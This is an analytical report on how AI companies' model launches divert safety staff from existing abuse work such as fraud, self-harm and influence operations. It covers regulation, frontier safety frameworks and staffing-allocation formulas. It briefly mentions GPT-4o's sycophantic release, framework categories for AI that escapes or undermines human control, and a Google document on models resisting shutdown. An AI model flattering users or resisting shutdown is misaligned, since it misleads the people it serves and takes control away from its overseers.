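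Even with such a small sample, the true reply rate is unlikely to be above about 25% if the 20 reports were typical. However, OpenAI may have reviewed some of the reports it didn't answer. A single test also can't show whether service had recently got worse. If researchers sent a similar batch every week in several categories, they could compare reply times before, during and after a launch without the company's help.

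### Incident databases

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of events where an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a news story or other report. Editors check submissions and group those about the same event, so a single incident may have dozens of articles attached. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories. The monitor separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly have followed.

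Both projects count events that somebody wrote about. Users made millions of sexualised images with Grok in January 2026, but an editor could reasonably record them all as one incident. Neither project would count a pensioner's loss to a scam written by a chatbot unless a journalist heard about it and somebody knew that the scammer had used a chatbot, which most victims would have no way of knowing.

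Press attention can also produce a false increase in recorded incidents after a launch. Suppose a chatbot is involved in 100 harmful events every month, and journalists normally report two. If a famous new model attracts more reporters and they report six, recorded incidents triple although the amount of harm hasn't changed. Recorded incidents for an old model can fall without any drop in harm, since reporters tend to lose interest in it even when millions of people still use it.

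Incidents can become public months after the harm occurred, which makes counts by publication date misleading. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued in August, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-5. A count by publication date would place his death just after the launch of a model released after he died. Counting by the date of the harm avoids this error, but makes the most recent months look safer than they were until lawsuits are filed and investigations are published. An analyst who compares the month after a launch with the same month a year earlier should therefore wait long enough for those reports to appear before drawing conclusions.

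These databases are better for noticing kinds of harm a company has overlooked. Several similar stories about delusional users would have been a good reason to ask whether OpenAI had anyone looking for such users, even though the stories could not show how many there were.

### Moderator numbers under EU law

The Digital Services Act has common rules for online services and a stricter tier for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT entered the stricter tier on 31 August 2026 as a "very large online search engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of September, well above the threshold.

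OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It will have to report on moderation every six months instead of every year, with the first report due by about March. But it may not have to disclose how many moderators it has. The text of the law, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, applies that requirement to very large platforms and doesn't mention search engines. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) treats it as covering both. The law's wording favours the narrower reading, so OpenAI can probably keep the number private because ChatGPT is classified as a search engine.

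Moderator numbers would be only modestly useful anyway, because the law requires companies to report them by language. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, reports that TikTok lists 38 moderators for Bulgarian and 29 for Croatian. If TikTok moved half of its Bulgarian-language moderators from fraud to testing a new product but kept them in the same department, the published number could stay at 38.

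Other duties in the stricter tier look more promising. OpenAI will have to assess risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and they expect the Commission to settle many open questions as it supervises OpenAI. It may take a while to learn whether the duties also cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. A romance scammer's request for 50 messages could easily be one of these. If the duties do cover them, researchers could ask for weekly waiting times by category.

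Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, complained that inconsistent data and the lack of a standard structure made platforms hard to compare. The European Commission has introduced common templates for transparency reports, which make comparison easier, but yearly or half-yearly figures are still too coarse to show the effects of a launch.

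### Job advertisements, former staff and prospectuses

Job advertisements are public, detailed and dated, but they only describe vacancies. Five new openings for fraud analysts could mean that the fraud team is growing, that five people have resigned, or that the company is replacing people it moved to a launch. Researchers who saved the advertisements every week could see which work a company was hiring for around each release, but they would still need to know who already did that work.

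Former employees can describe what managers told people to stop doing, which no public dataset contains, but those who speak out are an unusual group. Most prominent departures from OpenAI involved researchers or managers who worried about catastrophic risks and may have known little about the fraud queue. An outsourced reviewer who knows that queue well has a smaller audience and may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. Accounts from several people on the same team would be much stronger evidence than a single account, especially with dates or internal documents.

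A company that sells shares to the US public must publish a prospectus. US securities rules require it to describe its workforce, including the number of employees, to the extent that this matters to investors. A single company-wide total could satisfy that requirement without showing who works on abuse. The section on risks could reveal more if a company admitted that frequent launches strained its safety teams, since managers can face legal claims for misleading investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially submitted drafts by mid-2026. The rules let companies keep a draft private until 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors.

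### What California requires

SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier AI companies, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to release a safety report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

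SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Thousands of separate scams don't meet this definition, however much the victims lose in total. The framework that Anthropic published to comply with the law covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control by AI systems; and harmful manipulation. The law doesn't require companies to publish how many staff work on each category of harm, how large a backlog is, or how a launch affects older work.

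SB 53 could slightly increase the displacement of abuse work, because it requires a report with every new frontier model but sets no comparable deadline for work on fraud or child safety. Writing these reports probably adds little work, since Anthropic and OpenAI already published system cards before the law took effect.

The protection for employees also gives limited help to someone who sees a queue growing. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. An analyst worried that a launch had left the fraud team without staff would more naturally use the company's general forum for safety concerns, and SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish the complaint.

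## Which kinds of abuse are most exposed

Public figures are not detailed enough to show which kinds of abuse lose coverage during a launch, but company rules suggest which ones managers are least free to neglect. In their frontier safety frameworks, the largest AI companies name a few severe risks and promise to check powerful new models for them. Fraud, child safety and harassment are not on those lists, so a company can launch on time with too few fraud analysts, but it may have to delay if it lacks the biologists to run the promised checks.

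### What the release gates cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an explicit entry test. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the capability behind it.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
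- Net new: nobody could have achieved the same result, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

Existing abuse fails the fourth condition almost by definition, since criminals were running romance scams long before chatbots. A scam that AI made vastly cheaper might meet it, because OpenAI's wording includes cost and scale. But the scam would still have to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, too fast or too irreversibly for anyone to respond.

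Three capabilities passed the test: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision, but the fraud queue requires no such sign-off.

The table compares this list with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was revising its list in August 2026.

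| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that escapes or undermines human control | Research only | Yes | Yes, at a lower "tracked" level |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | No | Yes, but exploratory |
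| Fraud, child abuse, self-harm, harassment, sexual content | No | No | No |

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. If the model has reached one of the listed levels, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before Google releases it widely. Anthropic's requirements are less strict than they used to be. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the current version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. That officer must also oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy, which could help keep staff in place when another team wants to borrow them.

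The companies leave everyday harms to other rules. Anthropic addresses these harms in its Usage Policy and its research on social impacts, and Google in its wider responsibility practices. Most other developers do the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 companies and finds that biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research are the most common concerns. Cohere was unusual in listing child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA in listing persuasion and large-scale discrimination. xAI's entry lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber weapons and loss of control. xAI released Grok's image editor in December 2025, the same month METR published the comparison.

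GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a harm that the companies left off their lists in 2023 may be missing from these laws as well.

Even for a listed risk, the gate covers only severe cases. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattack if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. An analyst who tracks ordinary phishing gangs works on cybercrime, but the gate does not protect that work.

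A gate can, however, keep some staff in place long after the launch. OpenAI may justify a release partly by arguing that its monitors will catch malicious users before they do too much harm. If managers then moved those monitors to the next model, they would undermine that argument.

### Persuasion, influence operations and elections

OpenAI used to test new models before release for their ability to change people's minds, and it had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion as a risk category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would instead handle the risk through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by watching for violations after release.

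OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It did not go through the five conditions one by one. Severity was probably the main obstacle, because there is no obvious way to measure the harm of a stolen election in deaths or dollars.

Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because the models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to a child or someone under an authoritarian government. Nine days after OpenAI updated the framework, it began rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A test of political persuasion probably wouldn't have caught the sycophancy,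 but Radsch was right that the danger extended well beyond elections.

One safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a chemical attack or a hack. It can also be good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Another argument for the change is that an influence operation may need thousands of passable posts more than one brilliant argument, and a test of persuasiveness would not measure a model's ability to produce them.

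Google came to the opposite conclusion five months later. It added harmful manipulation to its framework and built new evaluations with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). So a company can at least attempt the tests. But Google still calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory. It recommends only moderately strong security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would unfold more slowly and society could defend itself.

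EU rules then put the subject back on OpenAI's list. In spring 2025, members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft code of practice made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code includes harmful manipulation among four risks that companies must always identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian requirements, and the framework covers influence operations and election interference.

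The return of manipulation was mostly nominal, since OpenAI set three levels of danger for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control but none for manipulation. It called its approach exploratory and said that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework, which omits persuasion, remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

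OpenAI may well be right to rely on monitoring, because an investigator looking at 200 linked accounts can see a campaign that no test of the model would reveal. But relying on monitoring puts nearly all of the work after the launch, when the next launch may already need the same investigators. Under the old arrangement, unfinished persuasion tests could have delayed a release.

OpenAI's other measures against election abuse need fewer people. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a project to attach a record of origin to images and other media, and it has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California. It also publishes threat reports, and its 2025 framework linked to the February 2025 report as an example of its investigations, so OpenAI had people investigating influence operations even though no gate covered them.

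The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were the first national US vote since OpenAI dropped the category. They took place a few months after the company redirected staff in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has not said whether any of those staff had been watching for election interference.

Anthropic tested election integrity on Fable 5 in June, and its September threat report covered influence campaigns found up to August. But late detection does the most damage in the final two months before a vote, which the report does not cover.

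Like a launch, an election can displace other work, because its date is fixed and the same specialists often cover several subjects. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for one policy manager to handle election integrity, information integrity and fraud. That person would presumably have little time for fraud in October of an election year.

### Nine kinds of abuse compared

Three things determine how exposed a category is: how many of its staff managers take, how many of its cases need a person, and how long the shortage lasts. Suppose reviewers have no spare time and a late review does no good. The loss, measured in weeks' worth of cases, is then

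$$L = m \times h \times w$$

where $m$ is the share of staff moved, $h$ is the share of cases that need a person, and $w$ is the number of weeks. Take two categories that each lose a fifth of their staff for six weeks. If people decide 80% of cases, the loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6, or nearly a full week of cases. If software settles 85% and people only 15%, the loss is about a fifth of a week.

Release gates and legal duties should keep $m$ low, because moving staff away could delay a launch or break the law. Reliable detectors reduce $h$. $w$ is shorter when outsiders can see the abuse, because journalists and regulators complain sooner.

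In the next table, D marks entries based on documents or reporting, and I marks inferences. Some of the D entries come from social networks, where the evidence is better. "Gate" covers the three frameworks and EU law, and "duty to report" means a duty to tell the authorities about individual cases.

| Category | Gate | Duty to report | Automated detection | Need for human judgement | Quick outside visibility |
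|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | EU law only (D) | Yes, in the US (D) | Good for known images (D) | High for the rest (D) | Low (I) |
| Sexual images of real people | EU law only (D) | No (I) | Weak for new images (D) | Medium, to judge consent (I) | High on public feeds (D) |
| Self-harm | No (D) | No (I) | Partial (D) | High (D) | Low (D) |
| Fraud | No (D) | No (I) | Weak if each message looks harmless (I) | High (I) | Low (I) |
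| Influence operations | Google only, exploratory (D) | No (I) | Weak for single messages (D) | High (D) | Low (I) |
| Harassment | No (D) | No (I) | Weak (D) | High (D) | Low (I) |
| Sexual text | No (D) | No (I) | Good (I) | Low (I) | Medium, as anyone can test a model (D) |
| Cyber misuse | OpenAI and Google (D) | Critical incidents, in California (D) | Broad, with false alarms (D) | Medium (I) | Medium (I) |
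| Biological misuse | All three (D) | Critical incidents, in California (D) | Broad, with false alarms (D) | Low from day to day (I) | Low (I) |

Each "no" under the duty to report is an inference from the laws described so far, and some countries may have stricter ones.

Fraud, influence operations and harassment are likely to be the most exposed. They have few or no checks that can block a launch, need a lot of human judgement and are hard to see from outside. Fraud is probably the most exposed of the three, because governments and journalists take an interest in influence operations before an election.

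Biological misuse should be the least exposed, followed by cyber misuse. Work on known child abuse images is also fairly well protected, since US law requires companies to report them and hash-matching does most of the detection. Work on grooming and newly made images is much less protected, although companies count them in the same category.

The other kinds of abuse are harder to rank. Self-harm looks almost as exposed as fraud in the table, but after the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026, a manager at OpenAI would probably be reluctant to take people off it. Sexual text is easy to neglect, but a short loss of staff should do little damage because software can recognise most of it. For sexual images of real people, the EU ban should make a company build safeguards before it launches an image tool, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will review complaints afterwards.

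The cases support this ranking only in part:

- **FBI:** Small bank frauds lost most of their agents while child exploitation gained them, which fits well.
- **Facebook and Instagram:** Enforcement on suicide content fell furthest on Instagram, as the need for human judgement would predict, but enforcement against bullying on Facebook rose slightly.
- **GPT-4o:** Users in distress had no investigators to lose, and the tests that OpenAI rushed were for gated risks, which counts against the idea that a gate protects the work.
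- **Grok:** xAI acted eight days into a very public surge after months of tolerating less visible requests, which fits the prediction about visibility.
- **Anthropic:** Staff moved towards cyber safeguards while sexual text on an older model went unrepaired, though nothing shows that the move caused the neglect.
- **OpenAI in 2026:** Staff moved towards gated risks, but nobody outside knows what they left.

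The Anthropic case also weakens the structural explanation. When the company doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards, its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Its legal compliance framework does cover them, but Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to be careful with a model that could hack. Executives may list in a framework the risks that worry them most, which they would have staffed anyway. If so, the gate reflects their priorities more than it determines staffing, and adding fraud to a framework would help the fraud team less than the table implies.

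### The argument that severe risks need the staff more

If a company has too few people working to prevent biological weapons and cyberattacks, given how much harm those could do, moving staff from fraud to a launch would correct an imbalance, even if more scams got through. OpenAI set its threshold for severe harm high partly so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity.

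Anthropic says it publishes a roadmap of safety goals because such work would otherwise be hard to prioritise and resource, and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". On this view, work on severe risks starts at a disadvantage. A company can see fraud in its own records every day and customers complain about it, while a pandemic that was prevented produces no complaints.

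Some evidence supports this argument. xAI had two or three people for all its major risks, OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into about a week, and Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers missed 133 million contractor chats. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the cyber thresholds worrying and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's stated fallback was to halt development until it had specified the safeguards, but it still hadn't finished specifying them when Astra came close to the threshold 16 months later.

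The pace of launches can also harm gated work. Anthropic used to repeat its full set of severe-risk tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, after finding that the shorter one led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Companies also move people from one severe-risk project to another. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company postponed the first phase of a study of extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to put the resources into a broader security goal. Anthropic published both dates and the reason, but no company has published anything similar for a delayed fraud detector.

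Some of these failures had causes other than a shortage of staff, though, such as the release date that left less time for GPT-4o's tests. Without staffing figures for each risk, outsiders can't check whether too few people work on preventing biological weapons or too many on preventing fraud.

Even if severe risks do need more people, a company can take them from product development instead of abuse teams, hire them, or automate some of the work. Anthropic has already automated part of its red-teaming for biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, its system equalled or beat the best attempt by outside human testers in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days each time, while the testers had weeks or months. Anthropic reached its goal for this automation almost three months early, so it should have less reason to move fraud analysts to the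 next launch.

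## How a company should divide safety staff between a launch and existing harms

If a company can't hire or automate enough before a launch, it has to borrow people from existing work. It should take each person from the category where the loss is smallest, and stop when the next person would prevent more harm in their usual job than on the launch. A manager who asks every team for the same share of its staff doesn't follow this rule, and neither did the FBI field offices that left all their vacancies on the criminal squads.

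### The rule in numbers

In mathematical form, the company divides its staff so as to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i W_i \times \frac{n_i}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $W_i$ is the harm category $i$ would cause if nobody worked on it, $n_i$ is the number of staff working on it, and $k_i$ sets how fast returns diminish. A team prevents half of the harm when $n_i$ equals $k_i$, so when $k_i$ is small, the first few people prevent most of the harm.

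The exact curve is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect diminishing returns. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get, and moderators review the top of the list. The number of moderators, their speed and their hours determine how far down they get. Each extra moderator therefore starts further down, where there is usually less harm to find.

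In this invented example, three categories have ten staff each and the launch team asks for five people. The table shows the harm from removing each person in turn.

| Person removed | Child exploitation (W 1,000, k 5) | Self-harm (W 800, k 10) | Fraud (W 600, k 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.8 | 21.1 | 15.8 |
| Second | 27.5 | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| Third | 32.1 | 26.1 | 19.6 |
| Fourth | 37.9 | 29.4 | 22.1 |
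| Fifth | 45.5 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

Moving four staff from fraud and one from self-harm gives the smallest total loss, about 96. Moving all five from fraud would give a loss of 100, so the company doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Moving all five from child exploitation would give a loss of about 167.

The company also has to ask whether the launch needs five people. Suppose the first person moved would prevent 60 points of harm on the new model, and the next four would prevent 45, 30, 20 and 12. Moving the fourth person would prevent 20 points of harm there but allow at least 21.1 more elsewhere, so the company should lend only three people, all from fraud.

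On real teams, specialists can't replace each other as easily as the formula assumes, and losses can jump as more staff are moved. In the earlier backlog example, lending five reviewers did no damage, but lending ten created a backlog of thousands of cases.

Still, companies sometimes base these decisions on evidence. Anthropic had planned a regular check of whether its training data matched the principles it sets for Claude. Staff found that the check caught nothing that existing reviews had missed, so they stopped running it routinely. They later repeated it on a sample and again found nothing, so the loss from dropping the routine check was probably close to zero.

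### Nobody agrees on the weights

If fraud's $W$ doubles to 1,200, the loss from moving the first fraud analyst rises from 15.8 points to 31.6. The best choice is then to take three people from self-harm and two from child exploitation, for a total loss of about 122 points. Many people would consider child exploitation the worst category, but with a $k$ of 5, the ninth and tenth people there add relatively little.

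An increase much smaller than a doubling can change the answer. If fraud's $W$ rises by just over 6%, to about 637, the company should take one fewer person from fraud and one more from self-harm. Nobody can say how many stolen pensions are as bad as one suicide, let alone to within 6%. But the company can't avoid the comparison by leaving it unwritten, because any division of staff implies a set of weights.

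It can look for a choice that works tolerably well under several sets of weights.

| People taken | Loss if fraud's W is 600 | Loss if fraud's W is 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Four from fraud, one from self-harm | 96 | 171 |
| Three from self-harm, two from child exploitation | 122 | 122 |
| Two from fraud, two from self-harm, one from child exploitation | 102 | 135 |

The mixed choice in the bottom row isn't the best under either weight, but it is at most about 13 points worse than the best. Executives who disagree about how bad fraud is might therefore still accept the mixed choice.

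Regulators have named some factors that should determine which cases come first, but not how much weight each should get. In its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025), Ofcom asks large or higher-risk services to have a policy on which content their moderators review first. The policy has to take into account how many UK users might see the content, how badly it could hurt them, and how likely it is to be illegal. Social networks already rank cases in a similar way. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes review queues that rank posts by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes.

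Review time matters because a quick case holds up the cases behind it for less time. Under the cμ rule, a standard result in queueing theory, reviewers start with the case that has the highest $c \times \mu$, where $c$ is the harm done per hour of waiting and $\mu$ is the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in an hour. A case that does 10 points of harm an hour and takes 15 minutes scores 40, so it goes ahead of one that does 20 points an hour and takes an hour, which scores 20.

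*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that the harm from a delay in handling a social media post depends on the post's future views, which nobody knows in advance. A private conversation with a chatbot has one viewer, who may be the victim or the offender, so counting views would rank nearly every case the same. An AI company would need another measure, such as the number of people a scammer seems to be messaging or how soon someone plans to hurt themselves.

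### Catastrophes, permanent harm and duties

A launch decision often involves comparing a small chance of catastrophe with harm that happens every day. Suppose a biological attack would score 1,000,000 points, and five extra people on the launch would cut its probability by one in 10,000. The expected gain is 100 points, slightly more than the 96 lost elsewhere. If they cut the probability by only one in 20,000, the gain is 50 points and they should stay where they are. Nobody can estimate this reduction to within a factor of two, and perhaps not to within a factor of ten.

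The case for moving staff to a launch depends on how much they would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, as well as how bad it would be. The fifth extra tester on a well-staffed team may reduce it very little. Managers will probably learn more by asking which tests nobody would run without these five people, and whether any result could delay the release, than by arguing about how likely the catastrophe is.

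Permanent harm is easier to account for. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can undo a death or recall an abuse image that has spread. This is a reason to give categories with permanent harm a higher $W$ and to count a review that comes too late as no review. Permanence matters for launches too. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but not one that it has let anyone download. The case for borrowing staff is therefore stronger when the launch is of a downloadable model.

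The formula also treats $W$ as fixed, although abusers can respond to reduced staffing. In the example, moving four people off fraud raises the harm that gets through from 300 to 375 points. If scammers respond by attempting 20% more fraud, it rises to 450, so the added harm doubles from 75 to 150. Release dates are public, so if a company always borrows from the fraud team, scammers can predict fairly reliably when that team will be short-staffed. The company could vary which team lends people and keep checking a random sample of the short-staffed team's queue, which would at least show whether attempts were rising.

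Many people would refuse to trade a child's safety for any number of refunds, whatever the formula gives. The company can respect this by setting a minimum number of staff for child exploitation work before optimising the rest. If it keeps all ten people there in the version where fraud counts double, its best remaining choice is to move four people from self-harm and one from fraud to the launch, which raises the loss from 122 to about 132. That increase seems reasonable for keeping the promise, but it falls on users at risk of self-harm or fraud, so the company should be open about it. It also can't protect every category this way, because then it would have nobody to move to the launch.

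A legal duty doesn't necessarily determine how many people a company should keep on existing abuse work. US law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find, so a company that moved its investigators to a launch and found less could still report everything it found.

### Does launch work protect every category anyway?

A manager might argue that the company doesn't have to choose between the launch and existing harms, because everyone will soon be using the new model, and staff who make it safer also protect users from fraud and self-harm.

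Some launch work can also reduce existing harms. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 in 2025 greatly improved its answers to users with delusions, which no number of reviewers could have done. Other launch work is needed to maintain existing protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes small detectors called linear probes that read a model's internal activity. They take little computing power to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. A fraud engineer who spends a week retraining a fraud probe for a launch is therefore still working on fraud.

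A new model replaces an old one only as users move to it. Six months after its release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was still handling more than a million requests a day through a single service. Suppose launch work raises coverage by 10 percentage points on the new model and lowers it by 10 on the older ones, and 40% of abuse has moved to the new model. Average coverage falls by two points (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10). It returns to its original level only when half of the abuse has moved, and by then the company may be preparing the next launch.

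A new model isn't necessarily safer in every category. Fable 5 did worse than its predecessors on some self-harm tests. A better model also does little to stop a scammer whose requests all look innocent. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on safeguards covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, so a team could follow all of it before a launch without doing anything about ordinary fraud.

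A company could test the manager's argument by recording each hour of launch work under the type of harm it addresses. Retraining the fraud probe would count as fraud work, but testing for biological weapons would not. If very few of the fraud team's launch hours went to fraud work, the argument would be wrong for that team.

### Minimum crews and reserves

David Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, where the law sets minimum crews. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes these minimums a condition of every reactor's operating licence in *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*. A plant with one working reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on each shift, according to a table that the NRC reproduced in 2005. When the reactor is shut down or refuelling, the plant needs one of each. The NRC explains the numbers as a "margin of safety", meaning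 enough people to run the plant safely, plus one more in case something happens to one of them.

These minimums date from 1983, four years after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Before the accident, the rules required only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026).

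A staffing floor at an AI company would work similarly. The fraud team might keep at least seven of its ten people, whatever the launch team wanted. In the original example, the company would then take three people from fraud and two from self-harm. The loss would be about 97 instead of 96, so a sensible floor can add very little loss.

A headcount alone wouldn't stop managers from giving those seven people launch tasks. Much of the FBI's unplanned transfer happened this way. Nuclear plants also have a rule for this: while workers are loading fuel or otherwise altering a reactor's core, a senior operator must supervise them directly, and the plant "must not assign other duties to this person" (eCFR, *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*). An AI company could apply the same rule to whoever is handling urgent child safety or suicide cases on a given shift.

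NRC reviewers also look for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, so a crew of four requires 20 people, which leaves some room for holidays, illness and training. By the same ratio, a company that promises to have two people watching for suicide risk at all hours should expect to employ about ten.

Fixed staffing minimums can also go out of date. The NRC acknowledges in its 2026 guidance that minimums written for large conventional reactors could require too many or too few operators at newer designs. Under a new licensing route, applicants can propose their own minimum, but they must justify it with an analysis of the work and follow their staffing plan once the NRC approves it.

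This suits abuse work better than a permanent headcount, because the number of cases keeps changing and software takes over some of them. In its 2005 guidance, the NRC calls validation the most important step in reviewing a staffing plan, because it tests the crew, the plant and its systems together. A company could similarly test its staffing floor by running the fraud queue with seven people for two weeks before the launch. If the share of cases closed on time fell sharply, the floor would be too low.

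The big difference is enforcement. A nuclear plant's licence requires it to keep a minimum crew, but an AI company that sets its own minimum for safety staff can lower it the week before a launch.

A company could instead hire reserve staff for launches. Robinson worked on a launch at OpenAI roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, if each launch takes six weeks, reserve staff would spend about 40% of their time on launches. They could spend the rest labeling examples, checking old decisions and clearing backlogs.

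The reserve should usually work on the launch while the specialists stay where they are. But a reserve looks like spare capacity, so after a few quiet months managers will be tempted to move its members into permanent roles. The next launch would then have to take staff from the fraud team again.

### Automated review and its errors

Software is the cheapest substitute for borrowed reviewers, and for clear cases it may be the best one. It is much worse at distinguishing hate speech from similar posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined the 0.5% of tweets that a detector scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of them were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group, so they weren't hate speech. A platform that let the software remove all of them would be wrong in at least that share of cases. Having people check the list first could prevent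 those errors, but it would take reviewers' time.

If a company adjusts an abuse detector to raise fewer false alarms, it will miss more abuse, and vice versa. The Frontier Model Forum regards human review as slow and hard to scale, but valuable for ambiguous cases and for calibrating the software. The allocation rule can account for this if the company counts wrongful bans as harm. For example, automation that prevents 50 points of fraud but does 60 points of damage to innocent users increases total harm by 10 points.

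Ofcom's guidance is that companies using hash-matching to detect images of child abuse should have moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches. The number of moderators should depend on how accurate the system is, and they should first review the matches most likely to be wrong. The company should also keep error statistics and review the system's settings at least every six months. The same approach would work for fraud or harassment, where detectors are probably less accurate and need more checking.

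A company that is short of reviewers during a launch has a reason to let software decide more cases, but it also has fewer people to notice the software's mistakes, as YouTube found in 2020. It would be safer to introduce the automation a few months before the launch, measure its errors with a full team, and only then decide how many people the company can spare. This would still require engineers whom the launch team will also want.

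### Targets, owners and published figures

Ofcom's codes come closest to making a company keep enough people on existing abuse. The codes say that large or higher-risk services should set targets for how quickly and how accurately they moderate content, employ enough people to meet those targets, and measure whether they do. These services should also establish how often each kind of illegal content normally occurs and report unusual increases to their most senior governing body. Both targets are important because, in 2020, a speed target would have exposed the problem at Instagram and an accuracy target would have exposed the one at YouTube.

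Under Ofcom's codes, services should allow for outside events that increase demand when they plan staffing. The codes don't mention a company's own launches, but a service's targets still apply while its moderators are testing a new product. Ofcom left these measures unchanged in the draft update it published in June 2026.

Letting each company choose its own targets is an obvious weakness. A service could give itself two weeks to review a scam report and easily meet that target throughout a launch. The codes also concern illegal content on services where users see each other's posts, so they apply to X but probably not to most private conversations with a chatbot. Companies that follow the codes count as complying with the relevant duties under the Online Safety Act. Others can take a different approach if they record how it meets the law.

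In the EU, AI developers can sign the AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) and use it to show how they comply with the AI Act, although signing isn't conclusive proof. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI), commits signatories to giving the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company's governing bodies must oversee this.

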